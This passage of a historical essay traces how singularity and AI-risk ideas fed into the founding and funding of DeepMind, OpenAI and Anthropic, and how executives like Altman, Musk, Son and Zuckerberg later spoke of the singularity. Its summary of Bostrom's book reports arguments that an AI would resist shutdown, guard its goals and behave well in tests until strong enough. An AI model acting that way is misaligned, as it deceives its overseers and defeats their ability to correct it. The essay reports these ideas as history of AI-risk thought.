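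The institute then needed a new name to avoid confusion with the university. Some researchers it consulted also said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. On January 30, 2013, it announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). It had already passed its training in clear thinking to a separate group, the Center for Applied Rationality, and it no longer had the Summit, so it could concentrate on research.

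MIRI kept its stated mission of ensuring that the creation of "smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". But the people who had done most to warn about the singularity no longer had the word in their organization's name. The word now belonged to the university, which sold companies an optimistic account of technological change. The two groups still expected to produce some later Summits together, and the university's payment would help MIRI hire researchers for its work on safety.

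## How the ideas entered DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2010–2021

DeepMind's founders found their first big investor through the Singularity Institute's conference. Google bought the London company a year after the institute changed its name. OpenAI's founders had read the movement's warnings, and one of the institute's main supporters led the first investment in Anthropic. The evidence for these links is uneven, because some comes from emails and announcements of the time and some from what people remembered years later, when several of them had become rivals.

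### Shane Legg and the term AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had closer early ties to the movement than any other founder of the three companies. He worked at Ben Goertzel's AI startup Webmind, according to the entry on him in Kris Yotam's wiki. He heard Yudkowsky speak in New York in about 2000 and got the impression that Yudkowsky thought the singularity could happen within ten years. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had formed his expectations about AI in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

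Around 2002, Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrower AI is also real. He asked friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel explains that he also wanted to avoid Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", because it unfairly implied that existing programs such as Deep Blue were weak and because Searle had already given the phrase another meaning. He gave much the same account in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013).

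Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Legg seems to have reinvented it, and Goertzel spread it. The name let people say they were working on AGI without committing themselves to a singularity. In the early 2000s, though, even saying that could put a researcher on what Legg's biography calls the "lunatic fringe".

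Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), was a mostly mathematical study of AIXI, an ideal agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need infinite computing power, but theorists can use it as an upper limit to compare real machines with.

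Legg and Hutter turned this idea into a measure of intelligence:

intelligence of an agent = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V.

*V* is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts for about a thousandth as much. On this measure, a superintelligence is an agent with a much higher score than a person. The measure counts rewards regardless of what they are for, so a high score doesn't indicate whether the agent's goals are good.

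The thesis also considered what superintelligent machines would mean for the world and whether the subject deserved more study. The Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his work. The prize shows that singularity supporters valued his research, but his own statements about Yudkowsky and Kurzweil are better evidence that the movement had influenced him.

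Legg disagreed with Yudkowsky about strategy. In comments on Yudkowsky's blog in about 2008, he argued that solving Friendly AI would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose to someone else. Most AI researchers he spoke to thought worrying about AGI safety was "nuts". He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered the danger. He aimed to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

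If the first machine is the one that matters, and most people who might build it don't care about safety, people who do care have a reason to build it themselves. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic later reasoned similarly.

### DeepMind's first investors

Legg met Demis Hassabis while both were doing research at University College London. Hassabis had come to AI by another route. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he was the world's second-best chess player for his age at 13, and watching himself improve made him wonder whether a computer could also learn from experience. In 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. He designed video games, then took a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought he needed to understand the brain first. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, writes that Hassabis "was never part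 of the Singularity crowd", in a passage quoted in *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Hassabis needed money, and people in the singularity movement had some. Hodson reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 Singularity Summit because he wanted to speak briefly with Peter Thiel. In his talk there, Hassabis proposed a middle way between programming a mind's rules by hand and copying the brain's wiring. He said researchers should find out how the brain processes information, such as how it replays experiences during sleep, and write software that does something similar. At the same Summit, Legg joined Yudkowsky and Goertzel for a panel on narrow and general intelligence, according to MIRI.

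Accounts of the approach to Thiel differ slightly. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess. This earned him an invitation to Thiel's house the next day, where he made his real pitch. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which cites The New York Times, the chess conversation took place at a party in Thiel's home. The Times reporter Cade Metz has also written that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

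Hodson says that DeepMind raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. Mallaby says Thiel invested $2 million, which was roughly £1.4 million at the exchange rate of the time. Mallaby also thinks that nobody else was "crazy enough to invest". He can't know that, but it is plausible, because DeepMind had no product and few investors in 2010 had heard of AGI.

DeepMind is therefore the clearest case of the movement's network helping to start an AI company, but a poor example of its warnings doing so. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long, with the economy declining in the meantime.

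Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had co-founded Skype, invested in AI companies partly to gain some influence over their approach to safety. He had read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, met him and become convinced that AI might destroy humanity. By his own account, he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, but his investment fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

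Elon Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had backed both their companies. In Mallaby's telling, Musk said his rockets were the most important project in the world, since people could go to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that a sufficiently capable AI would build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. This story is a recollection, and it flatters Hassabis. But Musk did invest in DeepMind, and in June 2014 he told CNBC he had done so to keep an eye on AI, not to make money.

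### Deep learning and the sale to Google

In late 2012, Thiel declined to invest further in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, which calls the second reason bizarre. That reason makes more sense given that three researchers in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had won ImageNet, a contest in recognizing photographs, with a large neural network that autumn. Programs got five guesses at what each picture contained. Theirs was wrong on 15.3 percent of the pictures, and the next best team's on 26.2 percent.

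Large companies reacted quickly. Google bought the three researchers' tiny company in 2013, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to run a new AI laboratory. That December, DeepMind described a program that had learned to play seven Atari games from the screen's pixels and played three of them better than an expert human. By then, companies had reason to want DeepMind's researchers whether or not they believed in the singularity.

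Google's co-founder Larry Page also had his own reasons to buy DeepMind. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Hodson reports that Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. *Book review* relates that Musk may have helped by boasting to Page about his investment in DeepMind. Facebook offered more money than Google. But when Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, he mentioned augmented reality and 3D printing to see how Zuckerberg would react, and Zuckerberg was just as excited about those as about AI. Musk also tried to buy the company, but Mallaby says Hassabis turned him down because Musk didn't have enough computers.

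Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson and about $658 million according to Mallaby. Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000 percent, which would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into about £71 million.

DeepMind's founders also asked for a safeguard. According to one of Hodson's anonymous sources, DeepMind and Google signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale that gave an ethics board control of any future AGI technology. Another anonymous source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. The founders evidently expected their technology to become dangerous enough to need special oversight. But the board was a weak check on Google, which owned and funded DeepMind, and outsiders couldn't judge its work because the companies didn't publish its members' names. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that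 Google had rejected DeepMind's long campaign for more legal independence.

### *Superintelligence* and its readers

The movement's warnings reached a much larger audience in July 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The book's structure follows its subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, as Brundage (2015) notes in a review for the journal *Futures*.

1. Once a machine can do most of the work of improving itself, its intelligence might grow very quickly.
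2. The project that gets there first might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to let it dominate the world.
3. A machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to resist shutdown, protect its goal from change and acquire resources.
5. A machine with a bad goal would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough not to need to, so good behavior in tests is weak evidence of good goals.
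6. Unless people solve the problem of control beforehand, the likely result is catastrophe.

Bostrom offered a simple formula for the first step, in which the rate of improvement equals *optimization power* divided by *recalcitrance*. Optimization power is the skilled effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the machine supplies most of the effort, its intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance stays the same, but only linearly when recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued on the Extropian list about how fast this growth would be, and the formula organizes that question without settling it. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely case.

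Unlike the third, fourth and fifth steps, the second depends on speed, because several projects advancing side by side would keep one another from dominating. It was also the most likely to encourage somebody to start a laboratory, since people will want a project that might dominate the world to be in the right hands. Bostrom favored cooperation and warned that a race would lead projects to neglect safety. Goertzel (2015), who examined the book at length, took it to argue for heavy regulation and perhaps for limiting advanced AI to a small set of government-approved researchers.

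In August 2014 Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. The institute used the gift to fund AI safety research, and that July it awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. Musk's gift was about twenty times what the Singularity Institute had spent in 2011.

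The same month, Tim Urban, who wrote the popular blog Wait But Why, published two long essays on AI, illustrated with stick figures. He drew largely on Kurzweil for the case for rapid progress and on Bostrom for the case for danger. Musk recommended the essays and later that year invited Urban to write about his companies. The essays can't have started Musk's concern about AI, since he had been warning about it for months before they appeared, but they introduced many people to the idea of superintelligence.

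That February, Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, published "Machine intelligence, part 1" on his blog. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post a few days later, he asked governments to regulate the technology. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who would later lead Anthropic. These acknowledgements are unusually good evidence of influence, because Altman published them before OpenAI existed and had nothing obvious to gain by naming these people.

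### Musk's quarrel with Page

In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company exists because Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over the digital life of the future. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived.

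Tegmark heard Musk and Page argue at a party in Napa Valley, and published a milder account of it than Musk's in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He remembered Page defending digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and predicting that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. He also remembered the word "specieist". Tegmark independently confirms that the two men quarrelled, but he describes Page as expecting a good outcome, while Musk describes him as not minding if everyone dies.

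Page's view resembles Moravec's hope that machines would be humanity's children. Its merit depends heavily on whether the machines would be conscious. If they had no experiences, a universe full of them would contain nobody to enjoy it, and favoring people over them would hardly be a prejudice.

Sources disagree about when the quarrel happened, which affects what it could have influenced. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, before Musk tried to buy DeepMind, so it could have motivated that attempt as well. The New York Times puts it at his 44th birthday party in July 2015, about two months after Altman first proposed what became OpenAI. In that case, it could have strengthened Musk's resolve but not prompted the idea.

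Musk also gave other causes in his testimony. He said he had had "extreme concerns about AI for a very long time" and began to concentrate on it after meetings with President Obama and Google achieved nothing, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*. He was by then trying to show that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose, and a story about defending humanity suited that argument. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

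### The founding emails

Emails released in the lawsuit are better evidence, because their writers didn't know the public would read them. On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation". Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

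Altman's first premise is Vinge's claim of 1993 that nobody can prevent a singularity that is technically possible. His conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a second laboratory adds a competitor as well as an alternative. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is *g* if Google builds AGI first and *n* if the new laboratory does, and that the new laboratory has a probability *p* of winning. Suppose also that competition makes both sides hurry, which adds *h* to the risk whoever wins. The total risk with two laboratories is

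p(n + h) + (1 − p)(g + h) = g − p(g − n) + h.

Starting the laboratory reduces the risk only if p(g − n) is greater than h. If Google's risk (g) is 20 percent, the newcomer's (n) is 10 percent and each is equally likely to win (p = 0.5), the risk added by the rivalry (h) must be less than five percentage points. The 2015 emails contain no discussion of this added risk.

On June 24 Altman emailed Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would try to be the first to build general AI and would use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and a five-member board would decide how to use it for the good of the world when this wasn't obvious. For the board, Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He also suggested delaying a public letter about regulation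 until the laboratory had started. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman's email became an exhibit at the trial, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

DeepMind had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to a meeting of its safety board at Musk's company SpaceX. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis felt that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to double-cross him. Journalists date the meeting to August 2015, but Musk had already agreed to the outline of a rival laboratory in June. He therefore can't have got the idea at the meeting, though he did attend while planning a competitor. Hassabis had wanted the best researchers to work together on one careful project, and OpenAI made that impossible.

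OpenAI opened on December 11, 2015, already in rivalry with DeepMind. That day, Altman wrote that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, later recalled Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, an article in the newsletter Transformer.

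The founders also used the movement's vocabulary. In January 2016 someone sent Musk an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that giving AI away could be dangerous. Sutskever told his colleagues the essay was about a "hard takeoff", the term Vinge had used in 1998. He explained that if a takeoff is hard and a safe AI is more difficult to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing was the right policy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied that he agreed.

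But in March, Brockman wrote in a draft answer for Wired that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. That is reasonable if takeoff is soft, but in a hard takeoff one system would get too far ahead for the others to restrain it. OpenAI's leaders had adopted Bostrom's alarm about superintelligence without deciding whether they accepted his account of how it would arrive.

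A reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives* wrote that Musk and Altman had both read the book and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. The comment is weak evidence by itself, but both men had already recommended the book in public.

Musk also wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding, because the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky led, committed $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

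### Effective altruism and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy was part of *effective altruism*, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. At first the movement focused mainly on global poverty, but many members later gave priority to existential risk, persuaded partly by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Moskovitz became the movement's largest donor.

When Open Philanthropy announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in early 2021. Another founder, Benjamin Mann, said in a 2025 interview that the danger from AI had become real to him when he read *Superintelligence* in about 2016.

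These ties don't make Anthropic a creation of effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, though it had become unpopular, which gave the company a reason to avoid it. Dario Amodei has also given a technical reason for his confidence in AI. While working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu in 2014, he noticed that the systems kept improving when researchers gave them bigger networks and more data.

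In January 2020, while still at OpenAI, he and other future Anthropic founders published measurements of the same pattern in language models. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, reported that a model's error in predicting text fell in proportion to about C^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power used efficiently in training. Ten times the computing power therefore reduces the error by about 11 percent. The gain is small, but it was predictable over a very wide range, so a laboratory could spend a great deal of money on a larger model with some confidence that it would be better. The commercial value of this was clear without Good's or Bostrom's arguments.

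In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn, who had come to AI through Yudkowsky's warnings. The other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology. Anthropic didn't publish how much each of them invested. Tallinn's role, recorded in the company's own announcement, ties Anthropic's funding to the movement at least as firmly as Thiel's investment tied DeepMind's.

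### Whether the warnings started the race

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to exaggerate, because he was teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted to stop OpenAI's work.

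Some of his claims are better supported than others. He can speak reliably about his own interest in AGI. His claim about DeepMind is consistent with the record of the Summit, Thiel and Tallinn. His claim about OpenAI has weaker support, since the founding emails of 2015 don't mention Yudkowsky, who probably influenced the founders through Bostrom's book and through people such as Muehlhauser.

Yudkowsky regards the result as a disaster. In 2021 he wrote that the launch of OpenAI had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among AI developers, and that nothing else Musk did could make up for the damage to humanity's chances of survival. He blamed Musk for making it a contest over who would control AI, when in Yudkowsky's view nobody would. That is a fair description of the 2015 emails, which are far more about keeping AGI from Google than about making it safe. But it is easy to go from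 believing that a machine could dominate the world to deciding to build it first, and Yudkowsky had done so himself in 2000, when he planned to build AI before nanotechnology arrived.

The deep-learning results of 2012 are a serious rival explanation. They led Google and Facebook to compete for researchers before *Superintelligence* came out. According to Brockman's notes from February 2016, Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founders about $1.25 million a year and was paying another researcher $800,000. Companies paid such sums because neural networks improved their products. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. None of this required anyone to fear or hope for a singularity, and it would very probably have produced powerful AI eventually.

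The warnings could still have affected when it arrived and who built it. OpenAI is the strongest case. Musk, its first large donor, gave money because he was afraid. Altman had published the same fear months earlier, and both men were open about it at the time. A businessman had little other reason to fund a laboratory without products or investors in 2015, although Musk also disliked losing DeepMind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced it, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and Hassabis told him a few months later that this was wartime. In the formula above, *h* turned out to be large.

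This supports a limited version of the paradox, in which fear of AI helped create a competitor that made everyone hurry. It is harder to say whether the race would have started anyway. Mallaby leans toward thinking the race was inevitable. *Book review* questions this, because OpenAI's founders seem to have acted for reasons that had little to do with wider forces such as rivalry with China. Google, Facebook and Baidu were already competing, but in 2015 none of them was in a hurry to sell the public a general-purpose AI.

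Tallinn backed both DeepMind and Anthropic, hoping to make AI safer. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that Anthropic took safety more seriously than other companies, but that he wasn't sure Anthropic or anyone else should be doing such dangerous work.

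## What executives and investors have said and done about the singularity, 2017–2026

In 2015 Sam Altman warned that superhuman machine intelligence could end humanity. From 2017 he more often described its arrival as a gradual change that had already begun. Other executives and investors used the expectation of superhuman machine intelligence to raise money or oppose regulation. Some who avoided the word "singularity" were preparing for something similar.

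### Altman's gradual singularity

Altman wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. They used to call this the singularity, but he thought it now felt "uncomfortable and real enough" that many avoided naming it. The word also suggested a single moment, and he expected a slow process. He thought the merge had begun a few years earlier, since people took instructions from their phones and search engines determined what they thought.

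Most of these ideas were familiar. Kurzweil had predicted that people would merge with machines, Vinge had argued that nobody could stop the technology, and Good had described machines that design better machines. Altman added that if people and AI both want to be the dominant species, they will clash, so he considered a merge "probably our best-case scenario". But an AI may not want to dominate, and if it does, connecting it to a human brain would not necessarily change that goal. His evidence that the merge had started is also weak, because somebody who can't stop looking at a phone has come under an algorithm's influence but hasn't become more intelligent.

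Altman expected the merge sooner than most people did, because computer hardware and the number of people working on AI were both growing exponentially, and "double exponential functions get away from you fast". But multiplying two exponentials gives only a faster exponential. If hardware and the number of researchers each double every two years, their product keeps doubling every year, whereas the growth rate in Kurzweil's model keeps rising. Altman may have meant this kind of growth, but that would require Kurzweil's assumption that discoveries don't get harder.

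In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted a "recursive loop of innovation" in which smart machines help people make smarter ones. He expected more technological progress in the next hundred years than in all the time since people first controlled fire, and he expected the price of many kinds of labor to fall toward zero. He asked readers to imagine housing, food and education halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost $12,500 after ten years. He wanted to tax land partly because it would stay scarce.

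Altman's proposed American Equity Fund would each year take 2.5 percent of the value of large companies and privately held land and distribute it among all adults. He valued those assets at $80 trillion and assumed they would double in a decade, less 15 percent because of the tax. That leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5 percent of it, shared among 250 million adults, is about $13,600 each, close to his own figure of $13,500. The calculation is fairly conservative. He said that American companies had on average at least doubled in value every decade for a century, so the payment doesn't depend on a singularity, although he thought AI could make it much larger.

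By June 2025 Altman was openly using the movement's vocabulary. *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also expected robots eventually to build more robots, chip factories and data centers, which would shorten the building delays in Good's loop.

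Altman called this singularity gentle because he expected people to get used to each new wonder and then demand the next. He wrote that progress looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. Any exponential curve looks like that. But he also suggested that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a month, and a 120-fold speedup would bend the curve even if it remained smooth. His terms also conflict with his predictions. Vinge's horizon was a point beyond which nobody could see, but Altman predicted systems with novel insights in 2026, useful robots in 2027, and people still swimming in lakes in the 2030s.

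He has since been inconsistent about when the singularity starts. In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). On another podcast, released on December 6, he agreed with people in San Francisco that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). In eighteen months he had gone from saying we were past the event horizon to saying the singularity was still to come. These statements are hard to disprove because a gradual singularity has no obvious first day.

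In the December interview, Altman also said that AI would be so deflationary that GDP might fall while people's lives improved (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). A fall in GDP would undermine his 2021 plan, under which the full tax takes effect only after GDP has grown by 50 percent. If prices fell fast enough, GDP might never grow that much, even if machines did most of the work.

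### Implants

Altman wrote in 2017 that a merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. Elon Musk had founded Neuralink in 2016 to make such electrodes. In 2017 he explained the company's purpose to Tim Urban, the blogger who had popularized Bostrom's and Kurzweil's ideas.

1. People already extend their minds with phones and computers.
2. They take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly, by speaking or typing.
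3. Superintelligent machines will communicate so much faster that people will be left behind, even if the machines are friendly.
4. An implant that carries far more information would remove the bottleneck and let people keep up.

This is a surgical version of Vinge's intelligence amplification. Its weak point is the assumption that people are held back by how fast they can speak and type. "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2024), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that human thought and action run at only about 10 bits a second, whether the person is typing, playing a video game or solving a puzzle. If so, most of the capacity of a faster connection would go unused. Neuralink's early results fit this estimate. The company reported in 2024 that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed below the shoulders, had moved a cursor by thought at 8 bits a second,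 and that its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. That is a remarkable achievement for a medical device, but it restores an ordinary ability rather than providing a superhuman one.

Timing is another problem. In July 2026 Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent advances in AI, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. In September 2025, Neuralink had counted twelve people with its implant. If Musk is right that the singularity has begun and that implants would let people go along with it, it began when almost nobody had one.

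Musk had also decided to compete. In March 2023, about two weeks after registering a new AI company, X.AI, he signed an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He could consistently support a pause and prepare to compete in case it didn't happen, but a pause would also have given his new company time to catch up.

Altman has a financial interest in the merge too. In January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, his own brain-computer interface startup, according to the critical blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026). He wrote his 2017 essay more than eight years before the deal, so he didn't write it to promote this company. But OpenAI was now funding an idea in which its chief executive had a separate stake.

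### The singularity as a reason to invest

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has used the singularity more directly than anyone else to justify raising money. In February 2017 he told a telecommunications conference in Barcelona that a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years. He said he truly believed this was coming, which was why he was in a hurry to raise cash and invest it. That May his Vision Fund announced $93 billion in commitments, the largest from Saudi Arabia.

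The precise-sounding forecast has little meaning because IQ tests rank people against one another. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so a score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average. Among eight billion people, the highest score should be only a little over six standard deviations above average. The forecast was also little help in choosing companies for the fund. The fund invested in chip technology and robotics, but it also invested in the office-rental company WeWork, which later went bankrupt, and put $300 million into a dog-walking app.

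Son's later conduct suggests he believes what he says. He told shareholders in 2024 that he believed he had been born to bring about artificial superintelligence. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI and sold its entire stake in the chip maker Nvidia for $5.8 billion, partly to pay for its AI plans. Son is SoftBank's largest shareholder, so he is risking his own money as well as other investors'.

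Altman gave investors a more careful argument in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each further step in intelligence requires, say, ten times the resources of the last. Vinge had used a similar logarithm to explain how progress might stall. Altman drew the opposite conclusion because he thought the economic value of steady gains in intelligence was "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

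That conclusion is valid if the added value grows faster than the added cost. If each step costs ten times as much and is worth twenty times as much, investors should keep paying, but if it is worth only five times as much, they should eventually stop. Altman supported his separate claim that AI was rapidly getting cheaper by citing a roughly 150-fold fall in the price of using OpenAI's models between early 2023 and mid-2024. He gave no comparable figures for his claim about value, which matters most to an investor.

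In September 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to create a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and that with ten gigawatts AI might work out how to cure cancer. In the same post he promised news about financing and called more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that many of his statements seem more like "pitches" than attempts to speak thoughtfully about the future. Some of them are pitches, but he may also believe them, since he had published his views on superhuman AI before OpenAI existed.

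Mark Zuckerberg came to the subject late. When Hassabis tested him over dinner before selling DeepMind, Zuckerberg was as excited about 3D printing as about AI. In June 2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, after agreeing to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the new group. In a letter that July, "Personal Superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, though he didn't call this a singularity. He promised people their own superintelligence to help them pursue their goals, and contrasted it with a central system that did all the valuable work.

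Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. Investors were less sure, and Meta's shares fell about 11 percent in one day that October after the company forecast still higher spending. Zuckerberg could continue anyway because he controls most of Meta's shareholder votes. In this case, talk of superintelligence made it harder to raise money, at least for a while.

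Fear of AI has also helped companies raise money. In 2022 Anthropic announced a $580 million funding round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed later that year. He donated to work on existential risk, and Anthropic's emphasis on safety probably made it more attractive to him.

### Leaders who avoid the word

Fisher and Severini say some believers stopped using the movement's language because Kurzweil's account of history seemed mystical to them, but doubt that these believers also gave up his assumptions. Mustafa Suleyman may be an example. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he dismissed arguments about whether and when the singularity would happen as a distraction from nearer dangers. Two years later he set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft. He said the team's aim was "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems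 that work on particular problems within limits, and that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control.

Dario Amodei has given the most detailed reasons for rejecting the idea of a sudden singularity. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he argued that even a very intelligent machine could not transform the world in seconds or days, because cells take time to grow, some questions need data nobody has collected, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and laws and habits slow change. He thought intelligence would get around some of these obstacles over time, and predicted that powerful AI could compress the next fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten.

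That would be ten times the normal pace. Altman, too, wrote of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, and he called the result a singularity. Much of the difference between the two men on this point is vocabulary. Another Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, is less reluctant to use the word. In "Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story", a 2026 issue of his newsletter Import AI, he warned that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor.

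Altman has also changed his language. On May 1, 2026, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasts this with his old essay on merging, but he had proposed the merge as a way for people to avoid being replaced, which weakens the contrast. His prediction that whole classes of jobs will disappear is harder to reconcile with the new message.

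### From Nick Land to Andreessen

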